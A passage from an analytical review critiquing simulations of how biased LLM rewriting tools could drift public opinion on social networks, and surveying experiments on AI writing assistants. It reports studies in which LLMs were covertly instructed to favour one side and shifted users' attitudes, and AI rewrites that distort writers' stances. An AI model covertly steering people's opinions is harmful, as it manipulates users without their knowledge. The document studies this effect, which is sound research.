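The ratios of 9.2 and 8.9 come from the simulations of opinion on abortion. Each is the highest value in a grid of settings, so a typical combination of stubbornness and starting opinions would have a lower ratio. The maximum also depends on where the researchers chose to end the grid. The formula for a straight-line AI that edits every post limits the ratio to 9 when stubbornness is 0.1 and 19 when it is 0.05, so adding a less stubborn population would probably have raised the highest ratio without any change in the LLM. The difference between the May and November figures is too small to matter.

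The researchers' divisor is less clear. In the straight-line example with 60% adoption, the drift is 0.098. If the one-off bias counts only edits by adopters, it averages 0.054 over the population, giving a ratio of 1.82. If it counts an edit for every user, including the 40% who never use the AI, it is 0.09, giving a ratio of 1.09.

The paper defines the one-off bias as an average over all users, with f applied to each of them, and refers to that definition when it explains the ratios. Taken literally, this means that the denominator includes edits that never happen in the simulation. For a straight-line AI, the ratio would then be

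φ(1−λ) / [λ + (1−λ)·φ·(1−m)]

As the edits weaken and m approaches 1, this approaches φ(1−λ)/λ. With a stubbornness of 0.1, the ceiling falls from 9 at full adoption to 5.4 at 60% adoption.

A ratio of 8.9 or 9.2 would then be far too high for a straight line at that level of stubbornness. Either stubbornness would have to be about 0.06, or f would have to be steeper than any straight line with m below 1. A slightly steeper f would be enough. If stubbornness were 0.1 and the users' opinions lay on a stretch of f with a slope of 1.08, the ratio would be about 9.5 even with all users in the denominator. If the researchers counted only the adopters' edits, 9.2 would still be slightly above the ceiling of 9, but random variation or a slight bend in the curve could account for the difference.

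The one-off bias and the drift depend on different parts of the curve, whichever denominator the study used. The one-off bias measures how the LLM shifts posts that express users' innate opinions, which cluster around 0.25 and 0.75. The drift mostly reflects how it shifts posts that express the opinions users hold later, which are nearer the middle. With the bent curve and κ at 0.4, the one-off bias over all users is 0.051, and the drift of 0.175 is 3.4 times as large. If the LLM lowered posts at 0.25 by 0.04 instead of raising them by 0.03, but treated posts above 0.35 as before, the shifts at the two camps' innate opinions would almost cancel, and the one-off bias would be only 0.009. The drift would stay the same, because the opponents leave 0.25 at the first step and users would still settle in the same place, so the ratio would rise to about 19.

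A high ratio may therefore mean that social influence has amplified a small bias over many steps, or that the one-off bias poorly predicts how the AI treats the posts people write later. Both could be true of gemma, whose rewrites sometimes strengthen opposition as well as support. Reporting the drift itself for a few realistic populations would have been more useful.

If the highest ratio, 9.2, came from a population with a stubbornness of 0.1 and κ at 0.4, the drift couldn't have exceeded 0.46, even with every adopter's post at 1. Dividing that limit by 9.2 gives a one-off bias of at most 0.05. The Next Web put its account of the simulations under the heading "Small pushes, big drift", but neither Wachter and colleagues in their press release nor the University of Oxford in its later announcement gave a figure for the drift.

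### Users whose opinions never settled

Tsirtsis and colleagues measured how much opinions changed from one step to the next. At low stubbornness, the opinions of some users on the Twitter and Google Plus networks never settled, although the average did.

Three users in a ring show how both are possible. Each user follows only the next one, everyone's innate opinion is 0.5, and everyone's stubbornness is 0.3. For simplicity, suppose an extreme AI turns any post above 0.5 into a 0.9 and any post below 0.5 into a 0.1. A user who reads a 0.9 moves to 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.78, and one who reads a 0.1 moves to 0.22. If one user starts at 0.78 and the other two at 0.22, the high opinion passes to a different user at every step, so nobody's opinion ever settles even though the average stays at about 0.41.

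The endless circling depends on everyone updating at the same moment. If the three users posted one at a time in random order, they would eventually all be on the same side, and the changes would stop. People on a real platform don't all post at once, so the simulated users who never settle probably don't predict how anyone would behave.

They show that some of the fitted curves have a slope above 1 somewhere, because every opinion would settle if the steepest slope of f, multiplied by 1−λ, were below 1 for every user.

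This argument gives only a low minimum for the steepest slope. With an average stubbornness of 0.3 and a spread of 0.05, the least stubborn of the 81,306 Twitter users would have a stubbornness of about 0.09. If opinions in such a population were still changing, the steepest slope would only have to be above 1.1, compared with 1.43 if everyone's stubbornness were exactly 0.3. A curve also isn't necessarily gentle just because opinions settled. On Facebook, every user's opinion settled under curves that kept some users' opinions moving on the other two networks, so opinions can settle even when the condition fails.

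The researchers note the difference between Facebook and the other networks but don't explain it. A likely reason is that Facebook friendships run both ways, so an opinion can't circulate through a ring of one-way links. The Facebook data also contain no pairs of friends who read only each other and could therefore swap opinions at every step. Everyone in the data is either one of the ten people whose contacts McAuley and Leskovec collected or a friend of one of them. Those ten had about 400 friends each. An average of 400 opinions changes very little from one step to the next, so these ten people would steady the opinions of everyone who reads their posts.

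### How similar were the three networks?

Tsirtsis and colleagues made a grid for each of the six tweet topics on each of the three networks. They call the results on the Facebook and Google Plus networks "qualitatively similar" to those on Twitter. The similarity is in the overall pattern of the average drift, including its direction and its growth as users become less stubborn. It doesn't extend to whether individual users settle, and the size of the drift may have differed between networks.

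The agreement among the three networks rules out a drift that appears only on sparse networks, or only where popular accounts can influence people without being influenced by them.

The three networks are not independent tests, because all of them come from the same researchers' collections of personal contacts, and Tsirtsis and colleagues gave them the same kind of population, with leanings assigned at random, and the same curves for gemma's edits. Random leanings make the networks more alike, because users who read many accounts get roughly the same mix of opinions in any network. At the start, with κ at 0.4 and equal weights, the average opinion among the accounts that an average user reads typically differs from the population's average by about 0.06 on Twitter (22 accounts), 0.04 on Facebook (44 accounts) and 0.02 on Google Plus (127 accounts).

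If gemma's curve has a tipping point, those differences should affect how suddenly a population's opinion shifts. Most Google Plus users read posts with about the same average opinion, so they would tend to reach the steep part of the curve together, while some Twitter users would reach it well before others. The networks might differ more if supporters and opponents mostly read posts from their own side. Opponents who rarely saw a supporter's post could then stay below the steep part even when the population as a whole was evenly split.

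## Would the drift survive different assumptions about social influence?

The Friedkin-Johnsen model has better experimental support than many models of opinion. Proskurnikov and Tempo note that it has passed tests in small and medium-sized groups. Tsirtsis and colleagues cite seven works in its favour, including a 2011 book by Friedkin and Johnsen on small groups and a 2017 study by Friedkin and Bullo of groups that deal with a sequence of issues. This is good evidence that people in a discussion average the opinions they hear and stay partly attached to their initial opinions, but much weaker evidence about how strong that attachment is when people read posts online. The size of the drift depends heavily on the strength of that attachment.

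### How stubborn are people?

The largest group among the cited cases is the 196 parties to the UN climate negotiations. Bernardo, Wang and colleagues (2021) modelled 295 meetings between 2001 and 2015, each as a separate Friedkin-Johnsen process, in *Achieving consensus in multilateral international negotiations*. Their simulated parties came close to agreement within the 15 years the real ones took, and the parties that gained the most influence were largely the ones historians of the talks would name.

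But the researchers assumed, without measuring it, that a party was more stubborn the more often it spoke at a meeting. They capped stubbornness at 0.95 and filled in random values for the 37% of meetings whose minutes didn't record who spoke. The opinions were abstract numbers that didn't correspond to any particular climate policy. The study therefore supports the general idea that stubborn parties can reach agreement over many meetings, but it can't show whether 0.3 is a realistic λ for anybody.

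Other papers that use the model give stubbornness very different values. *The Impact of External Sources on the Friedkin-Johnsen Model* (Out, Tu and colleagues, 2024) uses a common version in which the innate opinion counts as much as one neighbour. Someone who follows 22 accounts, the average in the Twitter data, would then have a stubbornness of 1/23, or about 0.04. The survey *Opinion Dynamics* draws the value uniformly at random for its illustration, which gives an average of 0.5 if the range is 0 to 1.

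The table shows how this choice affects the straight-line example, in which 60% of users adopt an AI that moves each post a fifth of the way to 0.9, and the average opinion starts at 0.45. To help judge whether a value is plausible, the last column shows where an opponent at 0.25 would end up after reading only supporters' posts at 0.75.

| Stubbornness (λ) | Drift | Final opinion of an opponent who reads only supporters |
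|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.326 | 0.73 |
| 0.10 | 0.234 | 0.70 |
| 0.30 | 0.098 | 0.60 |
| 0.50 | 0.048 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | 0.022 | 0.40 |
| 0.95 | 0.003 | 0.28 |

At 0.3, the main setting in the simulations, a one-sided feed is enough to turn an opponent of abortion into a supporter. Such a reversal seems unlikely for most people, though it might be realistic on a topic they have barely thought about, such as cloning. For abortion or atheism, a value above 0.5 seems more plausible. There would still be drift, but it would be smaller than the one-off bias.

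A good estimate would need repeated surveys of the same people and a record of what they read in between. *Boundary-Value Friedkin-Johnsen Dynamics and Influence-Based Centralities on Networks* (2026) lists this kind of estimation among future extensions of its own version of the model.

Who is stubborn also matters. Tsirtsis and colleagues draw everyone's stubbornness from the same bell curve, so neither side is firmer. According to *Effects of Stubbornness on Opinion Dynamics* (2022), unequal stubbornness on a network of mutual links is mathematically equivalent to equal stubbornness on a network where some people have more influence than others. Making one side more stubborn would therefore have the same effect as giving its members more influence.

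Suppose opponents have a stubbornness of 0.4 and supporters only 0.15, which still averages 0.3 over the population. Average opinion then falls from 0.45 to 0.35 without AI but settles at 0.47 with it, a drift of 0.12 between the two outcomes. If supporters are more stubborn instead (0.45 against 0.2), the average rises to 0.55 without AI and 0.627 with it, a drift of 0.077. In both cases the difference in stubbornness moves opinion by 0.10, about as much as the AI does.

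### People who ignore distant views

In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, a post far from a reader's view shifts that view more than a post close to it does. In the best-known alternative, the Hegselmann-Krause model of 2002, people average only the opinions within some distance of their own, a rule called bounded confidence. This can split a population into groups that no longer affect each other, which looks more like politics than steady convergence does.

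The drift can continue even when people ignore distant opinions. In the straight-line example, opponents start at 0.25 and supporters at 0.75. If everyone ignores posts more than 0.2 away from their current opinion, the two camps no longer influence each other, but each still reads edited posts by its own members. Opponents rise to 0.39, supporters rise to 0.78, and the average drifts by 0.098, the same as before.

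If people ignore opinions more than 0.1 from their own, an assumption called bounded confidence, small edits can still influence them but large ones can't, and the average rises by only 0.013. The AI moves an opponent's post from 0.25 to 0.38, so other opponents ignore it and respond only to their side's unedited posts. A supporter's post moves only from 0.75 to 0.78, so other supporters still take it into account. Supporters therefore drift up slightly while opponents stay where they are.

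With a tolerance of 0.3, the camps ignore each other at first. After about five steps, the AI's edits have made the opponents' posts mild enough for supporters to start reading them. The supporters move towards the opponents, who then find the supporters' posts acceptable too. The gap between the camps shrinks to 0.15, whereas without the AI it would have stayed at 0.5. The average opinion still drifts by 0.098. Whether this is a harm is debatable, since an AI that gets two hostile camps to listen to each other is close to what some researchers are trying to build.

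Li, Su and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the Impact of Large Language Models on Collective Opinion Dynamics*, tested a bounded-confidence model directly. Their LLM is a separate source with a fixed opinion on a scale from −1 to 1, and it doesn't edit users' posts. In the baseline setting, 100 users exchange opinions 100 times. Of these users, 60% never use the LLM, 20% consult it along with their neighbours, and 20% consult only the LLM. The team then ran millions of simulations with other settings.

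The average opinion moved towards the LLM's, so this kind of drift survives bounded confidence. Surprisingly, Li and colleagues found no significant correlation between the size of the shift and either the share of people who used the LLM or people's tolerance for other views. This may be an artefact of their method, because the LLM's opinion could lie on either side. Heavier use would then produce bigger rises in some runs and bigger falls in others, and these would cancel out in a correlation. The largest shifts in both directions came from populations in which about 80% of people partly relied on the LLM and everyone was very tolerant, as one would expect from the Oxford and Potsdam model.

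### Like-minded users

Tsirtsis and colleagues assigned leanings at random, so the camps in their networks are thoroughly mixed. Separating the camps has the same effect as making them ignore each other. If the AI's effect on opinions is linear and all users are equally stubborn and have equal total influence, the average drift doesn't change, because the network drops out of the formula for the average.

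With a curve, clustering matters a lot. The invented curve from the previous section barely changed clearly opposed posts but made ambiguous ones sound supportive. In a mixed population where 40% leaned in favour, it produced a drift of 0.175, because contact with supporters had brought the opponents into the range where the AI has the most effect. The table shows what happens when opponents read more of their own side. (Supporters' reading changes to match, so that everyone keeps the same total influence.)

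| Share of what opponents read that comes from other opponents | Where opponents settle | Drift |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (fully mixed) | 0.57 | 0.175 |
| 80% | 0.43 | 0.084 |
| 100% | 0.29 | 0.057 |

If Gemma's curve is steep in the middle, the random mixing probably makes the projected drift too large. This could be the most important omission in the simulations after the choice of λ. It would be fairly easy to fix by giving linked users similar starting opinions and rerunning the program.

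These small calculations treat each camp as an average, which is fairly safe if the stubborn users are well connected to everyone else. Wang, Xing and Johansson (2024) prove in *On final opinions of the Friedkin-Johnsen model over random graphs* that, under this condition, final opinions on a large random network are close to those on the corresponding average network. This guarantee doesn't hold if the stubborn users form an isolated community.

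### Users who react against what they read

In the simulations, a post never moves a reader's opinion away from the view it expresses, but a real reader might find a gushing post about feminism irritating and become slightly more hostile to feminism.

If one user in ten, chosen at random from both sides, moves as far away from the average post as other users would move towards it, the drift in the straight-line example falls from 0.098 to 0.060. Each of these users adds nothing to the drift and also cancels another user's movement. If one in five reacts this way, the drift is 0.036, and if half do, it falls to zero.

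Experiments could measure how many people react like this. The number might also depend on the AI, because readers who recognise an LLM's style could discount or resent edited posts in particular. That would reduce the drift more than general contrariness does, since the bias comes from the edited posts.

### AI systems with opposite tilts

If half of the adopters used an AI that pulled posts towards 0.9 and the other half used one that pulled equally hard towards 0.1, the two together would act like a single AI with a neutral point of 0.5. In the example, the average would drift only 0.011 towards the middle. With a 60/40 split in favour of the first AI, the average would drift 0.028.

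Out and colleagues reach a similar result for news media. They add two sources to a Friedkin-Johnsen network, one above the average opinion and one below it, and connect every user to exactly one of them. When both sources reach the same number of people, and all users have the same number of links, the average does not change. When one reaches more people, the average moves toward that source's opinion. For example, suppose the average is 0.45, one source is 50% above it and the other 50% below it, and each source has as much weight as a user's innate opinion. If the higher source reaches 60% of users, the average rises to 0.4725.

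That shift is small, but Out and colleagues also consider repeating the process, with people's new opinions becoming their innate ones and the two sources moving to stay 50% above and below the new average. Each round multiplies the average by 1.05. After nine rounds it passes two thirds, and the stronger source has reached the end of the scale. In their experiments on networks where everyone has the same number of links, a source needed only one more connection than the other to eventually radicalise opinion.

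The climate model of Bernardo and colleagues also restarts each meeting from the previous meeting's final opinions, but it produces consensus rather than drift. The difference is that none of their main simulations contains a source whose opinion always stays ahead of the group's. An AI with a fixed neutral point is an intermediate case, because with repeated restarts it would pull everyone to that point but no further.

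Opposite tilts are therefore a strong remedy if they are nearly balanced, but there is little reason to expect that. Tsirtsis and colleagues found that LLMs from different families have largely similar biases, and suggest this may be because they were trained on much of the same internet text. Competition between companies whose models have similar tilts wouldn't cancel the drift. Grok's pro-life tilt is an exception, but it appeared in explanations of posts rather than edits.

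Users might also choose an AI that suits their politics. If opponents used the AI with a neutral point of 0.1, supporters used the one at 0.9, and both camps read only their own side's posts, the gap between the camps would grow from 0.50 to 0.57. Average opinion would not show this, because it would fall by only 0.007.

### News from outside the network

People also read newspapers and watch television, and some change their minds because of a court ruling or a pregnancy in the family. The Friedkin-Johnsen model arguably includes some of this in the weight that users keep on their innate opinions. Proskurnikov and Tempo allow that fixed opinion to come from the media rather than from the person's starting point.

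If each user gives 20% of the weight to news that stays at the old average of 0.45, and takes that weight away from other users' posts, the drift falls by about half, from 0.098 to 0.048. This is equivalent to raising stubbornness from 0.3 to 0.5.

The news anchors opinions only if it doesn't drift as well. Tsirtsis and colleagues mention that media outlets already use LLMs to write copy. If the same AI edited the news and moved it from 0.45 to 0.54, the drift would rise back to 0.080.

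News sources that followed public opinion would be weaker anchors too. Out and colleagues prove that a source which updates its opinion as other members of the network do can hardly move the average. In a network the size of the Facebook one, with 4,039 users, a source that started 50% above an average of 0.45 could raise that average by less than 0.0002. A source that never updates its opinion has far more influence, and the AI in the Oxford and Potsdam model has this advantage because nothing users write changes its neutral point.

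### An AI that learns from the people it influences

In practice, companies train new versions of their AI systems, partly on what people have written since the last one. *Opinion Dynamics in Learning Systems* (Wu, Abebe and Mendler-Dünner, 2026) includes this feedback in a model of peer influence. A platform's predictions affect people's opinions, people then influence each other, and the platform trains on the resulting opinions to make its next predictions.

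Researchers at the ELLIS Institute Tübingen are mainly concerned with how alike people's opinions become, not whether opinion moves to one side. According to them, even perfectly accurate predictions make opinions more similar, because the platform in effect links people who have never spoken. An AI without directional bias could therefore still narrow the range of public opinion. In simulations by Li and colleagues, however, opinions were 38.6% more diverse when everyone partly relied on the LLM than when nobody could use it. The two models differ too much for these results to contradict each other directly, but the results do suggest that modelling choices affect the diversity of opinion more than they affect the average drift.

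Adding retraining to the straight-line example could either eliminate the drift or increase it. If the AI simply learned the current average opinion and pulled posts towards it, there would be no drift. If the AI kept its tilt and its neutral point rose half as fast as the average opinion, the drift would be 0.111 instead of 0.098. The increase is modest because people's stubbornness still limits how far their opinions move.

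*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) also focuses on this mutual influence between LLMs and their users, and sensibly notes that influence alone isn't necessarily harmful or irreversible.

### When stubbornness and AI use change

In November, Tsirtsis and colleagues added a variant in which σ_λ sets how quickly users lose stubbornness when they read distant views, and σ_φ sets how much less they use the AI when their own opinions are strong. They ran it on the Twitter network with gemma's curves for the six tweet topics, and report that the average opinion still shifted in the direction of gemma's bias.

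The Oxford Internet Institute study reports that opinion shifts further in the AI's direction as σ_φ increases and σ_λ decreases. This is puzzling, because by the study's formulas, a higher σ_φ means that fewer posts pass through the AI, and a lower σ_λ means that users stay more stubborn. In the main simulations, both of these make the drift smaller.

The straight-line example is consistent with the formulas. With σ_φ and σ_λ both at zero, the average settles at 0.548. Raising only σ_φ to 0.5 lowers the average to 0.545. Raising only σ_λ to 0.2 increases it to 0.590, although it should fall according to the written description.

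Gemma's curves aren't straight lines, so the description could be right for some topics. If gemma makes firm opposition sound firmer, then editing fewer of the firm opponents' posts would raise support. And if gemma's tilt is slight, the minority in favour will be further from the average post than the majority is, will lose its stubbornness faster, and could lower the average as σ_λ rises. But on atheism, where gemma favours the majority, this second effect would contradict the description. A simpler explanation is that the sentence has the directions reversed. Until the researchers clarify this, the variant is not good evidence about either constant.

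The variant also assumes, rather generously, that disagreement makes people more open to changing their minds, whereas bounded confidence models assume the reverse. A version in which users grew more stubborn when surrounded by disagreement would have been a harder test, and probably a more realistic one for abortion.

### How each assumption changes the drift

The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time in the straight-line example, where the drift is 0.098. The row on a curved AI uses the invented curve, which has a drift of 0.175 in a mixed population.

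| Changed assumption | Drift | Direction of change |
|---|---|---|
| Stubbornness is 0.5 instead of 0.3 | 0.048 | Smaller |
| Stubbornness is 0.1 instead of 0.3 | 0.234 | Larger |
| Opponents are more stubborn than supporters (0.4 and 0.15) | 0.120 | Larger |
| Supporters are more stubborn than opponents (0.45 and 0.2) | 0.077 | Smaller |
| Users ignore posts more than 0.2 from their own opinion | 0.098 | None |
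| Users ignore posts more than 0.1 from their own opinion | 0.013 | Much smaller |
| Each camp reads only its own side, straight-line AI | 0.098 | None |
| Each camp reads only its own side, curved AI | 0.057 | Much smaller |
| One user in ten reacts against what they read | 0.060 | Smaller |
| Two AIs with opposite tilts have equal shares of adopters | 0.011 | Much smaller |
| Outside news stays at the old average and gets 20% of the weight | 0.048 | Smaller |
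| The same AI also edits that news | 0.080 | Slightly smaller |
| Retraining raises the AI's neutral point half as fast as opinion | 0.111 | Slightly larger |
| Users lose stubbornness when they read opposing views (σ_λ = 0.2) | 0.152 | Larger |
| Users with strong opinions use the AI less (σ_φ = 0.5) | 0.095 | Slightly smaller |
| Users repeatedly adopt their current opinions as innate ones | Up to 0.45 | Much larger |

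## Do real users accept AI rewrites and change their minds?

A biased rewriting tool can shift opinion on a real platform only if it edits enough posts, users publish its rewrites, and other users read those posts and move towards the views they express. Tsirtsis and colleagues assumed all of this in their simulations. Other researchers have tested several of these steps on people, but each experiment covers only one or two of them and uses different texts and LLMs.

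### Do people publish what the AI writes?

Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) report the largest of these projects in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*. In their main experiment, 1,501 UK adults each rated their agreement with three political propositions, such as compulsory COVID-19 vaccination, from 0 to 100. They also listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then used the rating, the reasons or the paragraph to write a new paragraph, and the researchers asked the participants to edit it until it reflected their opinion.

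The writers edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs, and most of the edits were minor. When asked which version they would rather use to explain their opinion to someone, they chose the AI's in 63% of cases and their own in 16%, with no preference in the rest. They had already written their own paragraph, so convenience can't explain that preference. About half the time they chose the AI's version, they said it reflected their opinion better than their own did.

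Another 10,017 people, who didn't know that AI was involved, rated the paragraphs. On a 100-point scale, the writers seemed 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident with AI. Most writers had said they would not want AI to make them seem more extreme. In a second experiment with 669 new writers, some had to acknowledge a pop-up warning about such distortions before editing, but they edited no more often than the rest.

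This is good support for the assumption that users accept rewrites, but the simulations go further by having adopters publish every one. If adopters rejected 16% of the rewrites at random and published their own drafts instead, the effective adoption rate would fall from 60% to about 51%, and the drift in the straight-line example from 0.098 to 0.086. If they published only the rewrites they actively preferred, the drift would be 0.067.

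Real users wouldn't reject rewrites at random. They would presumably notice an opinion flip more easily than a slight change of emphasis, but people who edit fewer than a quarter of the paragraphs they are asked to check might miss some flips too. The experiment can't show whether they would, because its LLMs were given the proposition and the writer's rating, reasons or full paragraph, which made them much less likely to mistake the writer's side than an LLM that sees only a sarcastic tweet.

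People were more selective in an experiment by Møller, Romero and colleagues (2025), reported in *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media*. They put 680 Americans into groups of five to discuss cats and dogs, the health benefits of oats, and universal basic income on a mock platform. Some groups had no AI, and the others had one of four AI tools. Between 64% and 94% of participants tried the tool they were given. However, only 13% to 16% of comments directly overlapped with the AI's text in groups with a chat assistant, and 16% to 19% did in groups where the AI proposed ways to start a conversation.

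The difference probably comes from how much work people had to do to use the AI's words. Röttger and colleagues gave people a finished paragraph, while the participants who chatted with an assistant had to turn its answers into a comment. Using a one-click rewriting button is more like being given the finished paragraph.

### Do the rewrites favour one side?

The simulated drift also depends on the rewrites shifting most posts in the same direction. Röttger and colleagues measured how extreme a writer seemed, regardless of side, and when both sides become more extreme, the average opinion changes little.

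As a rough illustration, suppose an AI moves every post 0.045 further from the middle of the opinion scale. In a population where 40% lean in favour, with the usual 60% adoption and a stubbornness of 0.3, the average opinion would fall by about 0.013, towards the majority, whereas it rises by 0.098 in the straight-line example.

Jaques and colleagues instead found a tilt towards neutrality when they asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. Forty-five wrote alone, and 55 could use gpt-4o-mini however they liked. Extensive use of the LLM was associated with a nearly 70% increase in essays that took neither side.

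It is hard to say how much of that increase the LLM caused, because the researchers randomly assigned access to it but participants decided how heavily to use it. Twelve of the 55 refused to let it generate any of their essay, and only 27 counted as heavy users. People without a firm view on money and happiness may have been more willing to let an LLM write the essay, in which case many would have written something neutral anyway.

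The two results conflict less than they appear to. An LLM given the writer's opinion and told to argue for it will tend to argue strongly, while one given only an essay question may well cover both sides. If rewriting did pull posts towards neutrality, it would work like an AI with a neutral point of 0.5, and the average in the straight-line example would rise by only 0.011.

Both experiments suggest that people accept text that misrepresents them to some degree, but neither shows a consistent push towards one side of an issue. The evidence for that push still comes from the classifier scores.

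Röttger and colleagues also tried to remove the extremity. Telling the LLM to preserve the writer's stance did not significantly help. They had more success when they generated several paragraphs and used a program trained on readers' ratings to pick the one predicted to distort the stance least. This cut the distortion by 55%, but writers then preferred the AI's version in 49% of cases, down from 59%, partly, it seems, because the selected paragraphs also sounded less clear and less confident. A company that wants people to use its writing tool therefore has a reason to leave the distortion in.

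### What happens to the writer's own opinion?

In the network model, a user who publishes a tilted post doesn't become any more convinced by it. Experiments with writing assistants suggest otherwise.

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. One group wrote alone. The others saw suggested continuations from GPT-3, an early OpenAI LLM, whenever they paused. Without telling participants, the researchers instructed GPT-3 to favour one side. They repeated the instruction further into the text because the suggestions otherwise tended to match the view of a participant who argued firmly for the other side. The posts, as judged by 500 other people, and the participants' answers in a later survey both shifted towards the side the suggestions favoured.

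The researchers deliberately made the bias strong because they wanted to know what was possible. They also chose a topic on which they didn't expect people to have entrenched views, which made the test easier than one on abortion would have been.

Sterling Williams-Ceci and several of the same researchers followed this up with two experiments on 2,582 people in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (*Science Advances*, March 2026). Dolan (2026) describes both in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. Those who saw suggestions in favour of it ended up nearly half a point closer on a five-point scale to the AI's position than people who wrote alone. Another group read the AI's arguments as a list before writing, which had a weaker effect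 than seeing them as suggestions while typing.

For the second experiment, the researchers asked 1,097 people weeks beforehand for their opinions on topics including the death penalty and fracking, so they could measure change in each person. Participants who saw biased AI suggestions moved towards the position those suggestions favoured, while those who wrote alone didn't move. Warning people about the bias before they wrote, or explaining it afterwards, did not reduce the shift. "Nothing helped," said Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three quarters of the people who had AI help called the suggestions reasonable and balanced.

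Roughly 30% of people in the first experiment accepted none of the suggestions, yet their opinions shifted too. A user might therefore request a rewrite, reject it and still end up with a slightly different opinion. The simulations leave out this effect, so they could understate the drift.

Half a point on a scale from 1 to 5 is about 0.12 on the study's scale from 0 to 1. If using the AI permanently moved every adopter's innate opinion by that much, the drift in the straight-line example would rise from 0.098 to about 0.155. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because the LLMs in these experiments were told to take a side. If the AI moved adopters' innate opinions only a quarter of the way to its own version of them, the drift would be 0.109.

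Autocomplete may also affect writers more than rewriting does, because its suggestions appear while they are still working out what to say, whereas someone who clicks "Improve my post" has already written a draft. Naaman told Science News that he turns to AI only after writing down his own thoughts, so that he knows the seed of the idea is his.

### Do readers move, and for how long?

Röttger and colleagues had 7,996 readers rate their agreement with five propositions before and after reading a paragraph about each. AI-written paragraphs moved readers 1.41 points out of 100 further towards the writer's position than human-written ones did. The advantage was 2.87 points where the AI had changed readers' impression of the writer a lot, and was not significant where it had changed that impression only a little.

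In the simulations, with a stubbornness of 0.3, users' opinions move by 70% of any change in the posts they read. The experiment suggests a weaker response. If AI makes writers seem 4.5 points more extreme and moves readers an extra 1.41 points, the response is about 31%. Some of that must be due to other improvements in the text, such as informativeness, which readers rated 23.4 points higher in the AI's paragraphs. A response of 31% corresponds to a stubbornness of about 0.7, at which the drift in the straight-line example is only 0.022.

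This estimate is crude because the two figures come from different groups of readers and different selections of paragraphs, and because readers responded to a single paragraph by a stranger rather than a feed of posts by people they had chosen to follow. But unlike the value of 0.3, it is based on readers' reactions.

The AI's paragraphs also made readers more trusting. In another experiment, 802 readers each had 20 pence per round and could give any of it to the writer of a paragraph, who would receive triple that amount and could send some back. They gave 1.56 pence more to writers who had used AI. In the network model, this extra trust would give adopters larger influence weights. If an edited post counted for 20% more than an unedited one, the drift would rise from 0.098 to 0.104.

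None of these readers knew they were reading AI text. Møller and colleagues' participants had more reason to suspect it, because they had AI tools themselves. On average, they thought around 40% of other users were using AI, compared with 14% in the groups without tools. All four tools led to more dislikes, and participants in two of the four conditions rated the comments less informative and lower in quality. The researchers didn't measure opinion change, so the experiment doesn't show whether readers gave such comments less weight.

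It is unclear how long these effects last. Röttger and colleagues asked for readers' opinions only before and after reading, and Dolan notes that the autocomplete experiments measured only short-term effects. After their first study, the Cornell researchers were already looking into how long the effects last, according to AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023).

The simulated drift can occur without lasting changes of mind, because a post's influence only has to last until the reader next posts. Even short-lived persuasion could spread on a platform where people post several times a day. Someone who reads every day but posts once a month would pass on very little of a shift that faded within a week, although steady exposure to new tilted posts might sustain it.

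### How many posts does AI write or edit?

The main comparisons in the simulations assume that 60% of users post through the AI. The best recent data on real platforms come from Pangram, which sells software that detects AI-written text. Its browser extension scans posts as people scroll. PPC Land's *LinkedIn carries 62% of flagged AI content, Pangram data shows* reports that Pangram analysed 1,002,627 posts from users who had agreed to share their data, and excluded anything under 50 words.

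The table gives the percentages of fully AI-generated posts for April to June 2026, from The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop*. The last two columns show the drift in the straight-line example if AI edited the same share of what people read. At 60%, the drift is 0.098.

| Platform | Posts of 50 to 250 words | Posts over 250 words | Drift at the short-post share | Drift at the long-post share |
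|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 30% | 41% | 0.055 | 0.072 |
| Medium | 28% | 31% | 0.052 | 0.057 |
| X | 9% | 29% | 0.018 | 0.054 |
| Reddit | 3% | 13% | 0.006 | 0.026 |
| Substack | 12% | 10% | 0.024 | 0.020 |

These percentages suit the comparison in one respect, because the drift depends on the share of AI posts in what people read, and Pangram counted posts that people had on their screens. They otherwise fit poorly, because a fully AI-generated post may never have had a human draft whose stance the AI could change. Posts that people drafted and AI edited are closer to the study's scenario, and Pangram counts them separately. According to 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests*, 23% of articles on X were AI-assisted, in addition to the quarter that were fully AI-written.

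Leaving out posts under 50 words also removes most ordinary tweets, the kind of text used for the study's main curves. AI probably writes fewer of those, since few people need help with a ten-word reply. But Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, told 404 Media that the figures are likely a lower bound, because people who install an AI detector are more likely to block accounts that post AI text. He said the software mistakes about one in 10,000 human-written texts for AI, which is the company's own estimate.

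The exact share of posts written with AI is uncertain, but it has risen quickly. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) cites an estimate that AI generated about 2.5% of Reddit posts between January 2022 and July 2024. For *r/ADHD* (2026), researchers ran Pangram's detector on 100 posts per year from a single Reddit forum, each longer than 50 words. The detector flagged none from 2023, six from 2024 and 21 from 2025, including seven that mixed human and AI writing. With samples this small, the true figure for 2025 could be anywhere from 14% to 30%.

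An adoption rate of 60% is therefore high for most platforms today, but not absurd for long posts on LinkedIn. It is less plausible that 60% of users would all rely on one tool from the platform. LinkedIn's chief executive, Ryan Roslansky, said in June 2025 that its AI suggestions for polishing posts were "not as popular as I thought" (Ha, 2025, *LinkedIn CEO says AI writing assistant is not as popular as expected*). He thought people were wary because a LinkedIn profile is in effect their public CV. Much of the AI text on LinkedIn must then come from other tools.

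### LinkedIn removes the button

On 30 July 2026, Hari Srinivasan, LinkedIn's chief product officer, announced that the company was removing its "enhance your post" tool. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *LinkedIn adds a 'seems like AI slop' button*, reports that a proofreader that leaves the user's voice alone would replace it. The change also covered private messages, according to Engadget's *LinkedIn is testing a 'seems like AI slop' reporting tool*. Tsirtsis and colleagues note that people had by then used the feature for more than two years.

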